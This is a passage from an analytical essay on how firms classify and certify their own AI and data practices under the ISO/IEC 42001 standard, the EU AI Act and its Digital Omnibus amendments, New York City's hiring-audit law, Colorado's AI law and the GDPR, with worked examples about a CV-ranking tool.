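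An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the standard is not harmonised. According to Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, the standard sets requirements for processes but does not specify how to verify compliance with the Act. Neither the standard nor the Act gives customers grounds to accept the certificate as proof of legal compliance.

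Buscemi and colleagues tried to close this gap by translating the Act's requirements into specific checks. They acknowledge that this involves interpretation and leave room for other ways of dividing up the law. They separate *controls*, such as policies and documentation, from *tests* of how a system actually behaves. Their checks for technical robustness include tests such as stress-testing the system and simulating attacks on it, but all seven of their checks for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that a person can take over from the system at any time and that the system keeps secure logs.

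The ranking tool could pass every check on that list even if recruiters accepted its top five candidates every time. To find out whether oversight works, someone would have to plant a bad ranking and see whether the recruiter notices, or count how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking. It is easier to check controls from documents, so a busy assessor will tend to do that instead.

A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can still improve conduct because it makes companies assign responsibilities, as the most effective diversity programmes did. But those programmes made the person in charge answerable for an outcome, such as the share of black women among managers. An AI manager whose goal is to keep the certificate has a much easier target.

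### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute over the American start-up Delve raised the question of whether automated compliance evidence reflected companies' actual practices. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, sold AI software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and show compliance with privacy laws, including HIPAA, the American law on health data. In March an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused it of fraud in widely shared posts.

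The writer alleged that Delve had generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed certification work to unaccredited firms overseas, as Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported. If so, customers could have shown their own clients worthless reports in good faith. Some customers handled patients' data and might have wrongly believed they were following federal law, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

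Delve's founders denied the allegations. They called the posts part of "a coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, and blamed a malicious actor who had posed as a customer. The company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, it also said it was a software platform that connected customers with independent auditors, had never signed an audit report, and was closer to tax-preparation software than to an accounting firm.

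The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it in early April. Delve dropped some of its auditors and offered customers free re-audits, and its chief executive conceded that it had grown too fast and fallen short, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a Mexican university's summary of TechCrunch reporting. These events do not prove fraud, because the accusations came from one anonymous source and a company might offer new audits simply to reassure customers.

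Delve's defence is plausible in one respect, because honest companies that use the same template will produce similar reports. But a reader cannot tell from the text whether a company reviews access to its systems every quarter or has only accepted a paragraph saying that it does. Finding out means checking the access logs and whether an auditor looked at them. The division of labour that Delve described makes it harder to work out who should have looked, because the vendor supplies the template, the customer approves the text, and an outside auditor, whom the customer ultimately pays for, signs it.

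A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) of the AI Act does not need an outsider to sign off on its assessment. If a software company uses a compliance platform to draft the assessment of its CV organiser and a manager approves the draft, the first outsider to compare the assessment with the product may be an official from a market surveillance authority.

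## How industry practice returns to the official rules

Industry will have helped to write much of what an official inspecting the CV organiser can measure it against. Company experts help to draft the technical standards that spell out the AI Act's requirements. Companies also answer the consultations behind the Commission's guidelines, and they lobby when the EU amends the Act. These procedures are formal and documented, so outsiders can follow at least part of what happens, whereas in Edelman's account American judges absorbed employers' procedures gradually and perhaps without noticing.

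### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves many of its high-risk requirements vague. Training data, for instance, must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The company selling the CV ranker cannot tell from this how many applications from people over 50 its data should contain. A harmonised standard should answer such questions, and it gains its legal effect in four steps:

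1. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a formal request. It made the request for AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, draft the standards in a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.
3. The Commission decides whether the finished standard meets the Act's needs. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
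4. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. They can reject the presumption if the standard itself has shortcomings.

Standards are voluntary, but the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, expect them to become the law in practice because providers mainly want certainty. They describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton". Its outside is hard because it is a directly binding regulation with large fines, and its inside is soft because it leaves others to decide most of what a provider must do. CEN and CENELEC could specify precise measurements, or they could repeat the Act's vague wording in more technical language. In that case, a provider could follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity while still deciding for itself what "representative" means.

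Following harmonised standards, or the Commission's equivalent, also lets the provider of a listed biometric system check its own product. Otherwise, an outside body must check it. Makers of CV rankers and most other listed systems check their own products whether or not they follow the standards. The EU's data protection authorities asked for more outside checks in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act, but did not get them.

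The drafters settle so much that it matters who attends the committee. The Act encourages a balance of interests and mentions small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups, but it sets no quotas. A large software company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for several years, while a group that represents jobseekers would have to take the money from its other work. The engineer's experience is useful because someone who has built ranking tools knows which tests are feasible, but that person also knows which tests the employer's product would fail.

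Standards have worked well for ordinary product safety, where engineers can agree on how hot a toaster's casing may get. But a standard for how much lower a tool may rank equally qualified women would settle a question about discrimination. Kaminski and Selbst find it "downright bizarre" to leave decisions about fundamental rights to private standards bodies.

They also point out that European standards are less private than American ones. The Commission requests them, can reject them, and can write its own "common specifications" if a standard neglects fundamental rights. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards the Commission has requested form part of EU law, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. But Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will push back as hard as the Court might, because it is not a human rights body. It would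 have even less reason to send back a weak standard if that would delay a law that is already late.

Rejected applicants also cannot easily bring a weak standard before the Court. The Act gives them no right to sue a provider or a market surveillance authority, although national law or other EU laws may. Some questions about the Act will still reach the Court. A Bulgarian court has already referred several in a dispute over automated phone bills.

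Practice from outside Europe can also enter the official rules through the standards. World trade rules require the EU to base its standards on relevant international ones unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, and other bodies published AI standards first. Kaminski and Selbst think the EU is as likely to import American and Chinese values this way as to export its own.

By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk AI had been published. It covers quality management and does not specify how representative the ranker's data must be. The standards also cover the duties of high-risk systems, not how to decide whether a system is high-risk, so they affect self-classification mainly by changing the cost of compliance. A strict data standard would raise the compliance cost C in the earlier model and make the exempt category more attractive, and a loose one would do the opposite.

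### Guidance built from examples

Classification depends on the European Commission's guidelines, and the Commission asked for outside views both before and after drafting them. It opened the first consultation in June 2025, according to ActuIA's *The European Commission Launches a Public Consultation on High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they take into account that consultation's results and comments from the member states.

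After publishing the draft guidelines in May 2026, the Commission consulted again. It asked providers, other businesses, public authorities, academics and citizens whether the guidelines were clear and the practical examples useful, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification*. The Commission said it would consider only answers to its online questionnaire.

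Questions about examples suit companies that have products to describe. The software company could explain that its organiser sorts degrees into standard categories and ask the Commission to confirm that this is exempt. If the Commission agrees and adds the example, every vendor with a similar tool can cite it. A rejected applicant may answer the same questionnaire, but usually does not know which software read the CV or how it works. So even a fair-minded drafter is likely to end up with examples that reflect what vendors sell and how they describe it.

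Trade associations responded to the Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from the app industry group ACT, is dated 23 June, the last day for comments. The response from BSA (2026), which represents software companies, is dated 15 July, so the Commission may have extended the deadline.

The industry had already made some general complaints and requests. In October 2025, EAIF (2025), writing for European AI companies, complained that the Act contained vague terms, some of which conflicted with other EU digital laws. It asked legislators to remove or narrow provisions that added work without improving safety. It also asked for early access to near-final drafts, labelled as subject to change, so that companies could adapt sooner. That request is reasonable, but firms that build products around a draft then have a reason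 to oppose changes to it, and can point to what those changes would cost them.

Once the Commission publishes its final guidelines, anyone can compare them with the May draft. If an example has moved from high-risk to exempt, the published responses may show who asked for the change and what argument they gave. This would be much better evidence of influence than the number of responses.

The consultation also affected timing. A Commission spokesperson attributed part of the delay in the draft guidelines to wanting to take in as much feedback as possible. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this delay played a key role in speeding up the Digital Omnibus on AI. The missing guidance thus became a reason to postpone the rules.

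### The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law

The EU began revising the Act before its main duties had started. In October 2025, Council conclusions called for further simplification packages, "including on digital", according to *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the slides the European Commission used to present its plans to the member states. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November.

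The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists the consultations behind it. Three calls in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, another in the autumn drew 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms provided 106. Officials also held many one-to-one meetings with stakeholders. But the spring calls were about AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, with added questions on simplification, and the autumn call covered a package of digital laws. The totals therefore do not show how many respondents objected to any particular duty in the AI Act.

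The Commission did not write an impact assessment, the report in which it normally compares policy options. It argued that the amendments were technical and left no options it could meaningfully compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected this argument and accused the Commission of weakening protections under the guise of simplification. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected that the changes were substantive and the savings estimates one-sided.

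The dispute over registration supports these critics. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register exempt systems, such as the CV organiser, in the EU database, reasoning that the burden was not justified for systems without significant risk. It estimated that the change would have saved at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. It put the savings from the whole proposal at €297 million to €433 million.

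EU law gives two privacy bodies a say on proposals like this one. They are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they advised legislators to keep the duty, for several reasons:

- The public could see on what grounds a provider considered its system exempt.
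- Employers and other customers could check the grounds before buying.
- Authorities would learn that a system existed and could then ask for the full assessment.
- Without registration, providers would have an "undesirable incentive" to claim the exemption without thinking critically about it.

In the earlier model, deleting the duty would have lowered p, the chance of inspection, because the tool would not have been on the list from which authorities can pick. The provider would still have had to write its assessment, but authorities would have had to learn of the tool some other way before asking for the assessment. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) added in a press release that providers might claim exemptions "to avoid public scrutiny".

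The Council, which represents the member states, reached much the same view. By 5 March, the Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) had restored registration but required less information, and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament and Council kept this solution, which shows that the Commission had at least three options to compare: keeping the duty, deleting it or reducing it.

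The table shows what happened to this and other parts of the proposal.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Privacy bodies, January 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering exempt systems | Delete the duty | Keep it | Kept, with fewer details |
| Start of the high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support exist, with a latest date for each group | Consider keeping the original date for some duties; check whether a movable date harms legal certainty | Fixed dates, equal to the proposed latest dates |
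| Staff knowledge of AI | Replace firms' duty with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage it | Keep firms' duty | Firms must support learning but need not guarantee any level |
| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allow where "necessary" | Require strict necessity | Strict necessity |
| Rights bodies' requests for documents | Route through market surveillance authorities | Require answers without undue delay | Answers without undue delay |
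| Definition of a safety component | No change | No comment | Narrowed |

The privacy bodies got most of the details they asked for, though the start date shows the limits of their influence. On registration, they got less than the table suggests. Their first argument was that the public should see the grounds for an exemption, but the final law removed the summary of those grounds. The remaining registration requirement mainly serves their other purpose, which was to alert authorities that the system exists.

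The deal that Parliament and Council reached on 6 May, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), included the narrower definition of a safety component. This definition was not in the Commission's proposal or the Council's March text, so the Commission's staff paper on the proposal presumably never examined it, although it changes which products count as high-risk. The Commission had said that its amendments did not affect the scope of the regulated systems, but the text agreed in May does.

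Parliament adopted the deal in June. The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

### The official reason for the delay

The European Union says it delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. It argues that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the benefits of starting then, and risked countries applying the rules differently.

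This is a fair description of the problem for a small provider. Without a standard, the ranker's maker would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" meant, and in some countries it would have had no authority to ask. It would then have had to pay to test its data against that guess, and perhaps pay again once CEN and CENELEC settled on a different meaning.

The privacy bodies accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. Others, including its own guidelines, clearly were under its control. The privacy bodies asked whether every duty needed to wait, and suggested keeping the original date for the transparency duties. The ranker's maker did not need a European standard to tell employers in August 2026 how its tool scores applicants and where it performs badly.

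The delay also has a lasting effect because, as the EDPB and EDPS pointed out, a later start lets more systems qualify for the exemption for those already on the market. Providers of listed systems gained 16 more months to sell them. Both bodies had opposed the exemption since 2021.

### Learning from practice or giving way

Sharon Gilad's reply to Edelman, that regulators and firms work out a rule's meaning together, supports a favourable reading of this history, in which the EU wrote an ambitious law, found that what was needed to apply it was not ready, and adjusted. The AI literacy duty fits this reading best, because firms were already subject to it and could report on how it worked. They complained that a strict version did not suit every company, and legislators softened it without removing it. The standards also really were missing. The EU did not simply give companies what they wanted.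 It added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, kept registration, and gave makers of content generators already on sale four months, rather than the six the Commission had proposed, to add machine-readable marks.

Some critics thought Brussels had conceded far too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time.

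The less favourable reading is that the rules were changed to suit the firms they regulate. EAIF had asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months, and more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year delay. The delay was 16 months for listed uses such as CV ranking and 12 months for regulated products. The Commission also tried to remove a form of public scrutiny to save each company €100, which is hard to explain as a lesson from experience. The new definition of a safety component relies more heavily on the purpose that a provider gives its own product. The Commission quantified what companies would save but not what applicants, employers or inspectors would lose.

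The timing of a request cannot show whether it influenced the Commission. EAIF's paper came five weeks before the proposal, but the Commission already knew by then that the standards were late and could have reached the same conclusion on its own. Copied wording or records of the one-to-one meetings would be stronger evidence.

Both readings also assume that officials were responding to existing practice, but the high-risk duties had not begun, so no provider had yet operated under them. The Commission's information about those duties was mostly companies' estimates of what they would cost, and companies that hope for a lighter rule have a reason to estimate high. Such estimates can be accurate, but influencing officials this way is closer to ordinary lobbying than to legal endogeneity, since firms had no settled way of complying for officials to adopt. Endogeneity is more likely in the standards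 committee, where company experts can write their existing test methods into the standard that gives firms a presumption of conformity.

Unreadiness explains the postponement reasonably well, though the delay also suited the firms. Unreadiness does not explain the attempt to end registration, where the accounting was one-sided. Legislators partly corrected this after public bodies with a formal right to comment objected. CEN and CENELEC's drafts may not face objections from bodies with the same right.

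The Commission's original plan would have made the start of the rules depend on standards being available, so the companies that help write the standards would have gained from writing them slowly, at least until the latest possible start date. There is no evidence that anyone delayed on purpose. The fixed dates remove the automatic link between the standards and the start of the rules, but legislators can still move those dates. The July law tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, providers can argue for another postponement on the same grounds that the EU has already accepted once.

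## New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027, so it is too early to see how providers will use its exemption in practice. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, leaves a similar decision to firms. It bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also have published a summary of the results and told candidates living in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day.

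The law's duties fall on the employer that uses the tool, although a software vendor usually built it. Early drafts also covered vendors, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The city has power over employers within its borders but little over software companies based elsewhere. So an employer must decide whether the law covers a tool when it may not know how the tool works.

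### How the city defined a covered tool

The law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*. On an ordinary reading, a score that counts for a third of a hiring decision might well substantially assist it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then wrote rules that gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Under NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer is covered only if it does one of the following:

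- relies on the tool's output alone, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already used this wording in its *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), the second of two drafts on which it took comments. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 comments on that draft. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers' own organisations, wanted the "substantially assist" test removed because employers could use it to declare that the law did not apply to them. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it. Labour unions hardly took part in the consultation.

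Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow scope. Some remembered "substantially assist" as a last-minute addition, but the phrase was in the 2021 law, and only the department's definition of it came later. The department also made one change that broadened the scope, widening its definition of machine learning in the final version. The comments show what industry asked for, but not whether the department would have chosen differently without them.

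### How an employer can conclude that it is not covered

The rules and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Q&A, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), would give a Manhattan employer that buys the CV ranker from the earlier examples several ways to conclude that the law does not apply.

| Question | Answer that puts the tool outside the law |
|---|---|
| Does a computer at least partly choose the factors and their weights? | No, the recruiter sets them all by hand |
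| Does the tool produce a score, tag, ranking or recommendation? | No, it only converts or transcribes text |
| Have the people applied for a specific job? | No, the tool searches a CV bank for people to invite |
| Is the job tied to an office in the city? | No, the employer uses the tool only for jobs elsewhere |
| Does the output stand alone, outweigh every other criterion or overrule other conclusions? | No, another criterion counts at least as much |

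The last question gives employers the most room. If the ranker's score counts for 40% of the decision, and work experience and a writing test for 30% each, the law covers the employer. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, the law no longer applies, although the software and its errors are the same. Even a score that counts for half the decision is exempt if a single other criterion counts for the other half.

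Recruiters may not follow these weights in practice. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 50 CVs at the top of the ranking, the ranking alone has eliminated 950 applicants. The law covers screening at any stage, so this employer probably needs an audit, whatever weights its policy sets for the final choice. An honest manager who thinks only about the final choice could easily miss this.

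One of Groves's interviewees predicted a cruder argument, that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". That is not enough to take a tool outside the law, since the tool can outweigh every other criterion even if a person has the last click. But unlike a provider claiming the AI Act's exemption, an employer that decides it is not covered does not have to write down its reasons or register the tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

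The two laws can also classify the same product differently. The European Commission's draft puts a tool that searches CV databases and returns a shortlist in the strict category, while New York leaves it out because the people on the shortlist have not applied. The Commission classifies a ranking tool by its intended purpose, regardless of how much weight a recruiter gives its score. In New York that weight matters, so two employers using identical software can have different duties, and only one might have it audited.

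### What the audit measures

The audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward, and the *impact ratio* compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply, and the tool advances 36 men and 18 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. Auditors also calculate impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Black women. They do not have to examine age or disability.

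American regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method may be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws. One of the department's worked examples has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

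For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.0, but the ten highest scorers could all be men, and a recruiter who interviews only those ten would meet no women.

Missing data can also change the result. Auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and report only how many there were. Suppose 20 more people in the example above applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The ratio would fall from the published 0.75 to 0.60 if they were all women, and rise to about 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule, if they were all men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could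 fall below 0.8 once missing data was taken into account.

### What researchers could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for evidence of compliance in the autumn of 2023. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a jobseeker would, for up to 30 minutes each, and the researchers checked the results. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

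These figures do not show whether the other employers broke the law, because the possible explanations look the same from outside. An employer may have no such tool, may have correctly decided that its tool is outside the definition, or may send its notices by email, all of which are lawful. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the report where nobody can find it, or have decided to keep a bad result private.

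Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach. Researchers can count the employers that complied, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many the law covers. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

A follow-up survey helps explain the missing reports. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, a change that leaves no public record. Another employer published an audit and a disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

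By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Employers sometimes replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so later researchers could not compare the two. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

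### How auditors filled the gaps

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who conducted these audits, offered related services or knew how the law came about. Most liked what the law aimed to do but thought it worked poorly. The audit calculation is simple, but auditors spent much of their effort settling questions the law left open.

It was unclear who could be an auditor. The rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either, but they require no licence, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. Some interviewees calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised on reducing bias or certified other people's audits. Some thought they could give advice and remain independent, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Groves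 and colleagues also heard that some employers had used another of their departments as the "independent" auditor, which the rules do not allow.

Employers and auditors had even more discretion in choosing the data. The department lets employers limit the period or region covered if the summary explains the limits. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that their firm would never do so. Some vendors resisted handing over any data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access.

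Many employers had no record of applicants' sex or race. The department forbids auditors to infer either, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred them from names. One client without figures on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are, and the resulting table would look like any other in a published report.

Auditors also introduced a pass mark that the law lacks, the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines. In nine interviews, they described it as a flawed target that they had to address because clients cared about it. The law is about publishing results, but clients had started to treat it as a test to pass.

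Interviewees reported some benefits, saying that clients had written their first complete description of an AI system or had started wider checks on their use of AI. Several interviewees sell those wider checks, so they may be inclined to see benefits.

### Why some clients did not publish

Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, according to Wright and colleagues. Fear of lawsuits seems to be the main reason. A person with experience at a vendor told Groves that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", because a low ratio would be "grounds for a lawsuit". Other clients were waiting to see whether the city would impose fines.

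In the earlier model, a firm chooses the lower category when the cost it saves exceeds the expected fine. Here the firm also avoids the risk of publishing evidence against itself. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. A discrimination suit could cost far more, and publishing the figures could give someone the evidence to start one.

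The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although auditors had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish. However, the auditors were giving an impression rather than a count, and errors in the data could also have raised the published ratios. One employer removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, but it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

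### What the State Comptroller found

The city relied on complaints to find violations. The department's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants would normally learn only from the notice that a non-compliant employer has failed to send. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors checked the department's work on 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance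 reviews and the handling of complaints.

The 17 cases are only potential violations, and some of the companies may have had a good argument that the law did not cover them. Even so, two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different results, which suggests that the city had often accepted the absence of a report without asking why. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble checking employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. If nobody tests employers' claims that the law does not cover them, their reading of "substantially assist" becomes the one used in practice, which is how legal endogeneity could begin.

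DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the 13 recommendations. But in August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2021 law and the 2023 rules, and still invited complaints. The three-part definition had not changed. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

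Law firms and compliance vendors have described the Comptroller's audit as a turning point. In *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*, Thrift (2026) overstates the law by telling employers that anyone who used an AI résumé screener on a New York applicant in the past year without an audit and notice is out of compliance. An employer may not need either if the screener counts for less than another criterion.

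### Colorado's change of wording

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that regulated "high-risk" AI systems much as the EU does and required impact assessments, but the state replaced it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out the law and told federal officials to challenge state AI rules. xAI, a large AI developer, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on its side, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A bipartisan state committee had also recommended changes. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

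Colorado's new law drops the "high-risk" category. It applies to technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, housing or lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Instead of carrying out impact assessments, businesses must tell people about the technology, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct their data and obtain meaningful human review.

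Article 6(3) of the AI Act uses nearly the same phrase, but there it helps a provider leave the strict category, while in Colorado it determines whether the law applies. The table shows how each wording might treat the employer that gives the ranker's score 30% of the weight and two other criteria 35% each.

| Law | Test for coverage | Likely result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2021 law alone | The tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions | Arguable | In force, but the 2023 rules define the test |
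| New York City, with the 2023 rules | Its output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Not covered | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | It "materially influences" a consequential decision | Probably covered | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | It is intended for selecting people and no exemption applies | High-risk | Strict rules start on 2 December 2027 |

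Colorado's test is harder for employers to escape by adjusting a score's weight. National Law Review (2026) describes material influence as a meaningful role in the decision, and a score worth 30% would normally play one. Under Colorado's law, a rejected applicant should also receive an explanation, which New York's law does not require. But the employer still decides whether its tool has a material influence. If it decides that the tool doesn't, the applicant will get no explanation, and the public will again be unable to tell whether the employer was right.

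When Polis signed Colorado's law, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed its start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027. In New York, a definition written during rulemaking, after the council had finished its work, took the 30% score outside the law.

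## What happened when firms assessed their own risks under the GDPR

New York's auditors had two years of enforcement to examine, but the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has left similar judgements to firms since May 2018. Researchers can check one of these judgements from outside. Websites declare the purpose of each cookie, a small file they store in visitors' browsers, so anyone with the right software can compare the declaration with what the site does.

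### Four judgements that firms make

| Decision | Test | What a favourable answer saves |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new use of personal data need an impact assessment? | Is it likely to create a high risk for people? | A detailed written assessment and sometimes a wait for the authority's advice |
| Must the firm report a data breach? | Is the breach unlikely to put people at risk? | A report within 72 hours, a possible investigation and bad publicity |
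| Which legal basis covers the use? | Does consent or one of five other grounds apply? | Asking people, and losing those who refuse |
| Does a cookie need consent? | Is it strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for? | The data of visitors who would say no |

In an impact assessment, the firm describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. The GDPR always requires an assessment for some uses, including extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. An employer that buys the CV ranker would therefore probably need one. If a high risk remains after the firm's safeguards, the firm must consult the authority before starting, so it has a reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

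Firms have to judge breaches more quickly. A firm that loses an encrypted laptop can reasonably decide not to report the loss, while one that emails a list of patients to the wrong address probably has to report it. Firms must record every breach, including those they don't report, and the authority can ask to see the records.

Firms often hesitate between consent and "legitimate interests" as a legal basis. A firm that relies on legitimate interests weighs its own aims against the interests of the people concerned and does not ask for their consent. European regulators do not consider this an appropriate basis for tracking and advertising, but the firm makes the initial decision.

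Cookies also fall under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive. According to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, a site may set a cookie without consent only if the cookie's only purpose is to transmit a communication, or if it is necessary for a service the visitor requested, such as a shopping basket. A company that tracks visitors for advertising needs consent for the cookie and a legal basis under the GDPR for using the data.

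### Impact assessments and breach reports

Outsiders can see little of how firms make the first two decisions. Firms do not have to publish impact assessments, so outsiders can learn as little from a missing one as from a missing bias audit in New York.

Individual cases show how the judgement can go wrong. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, after one of its schools tested facial recognition to record attendance. The school had relied on consent, which the authority rejected because pupils depend on their school and can't freely refuse. The authority also found the impact assessment inadequate. Authorities see only the cases that reach them, so their decisions cannot show how often organisations make such mistakes.

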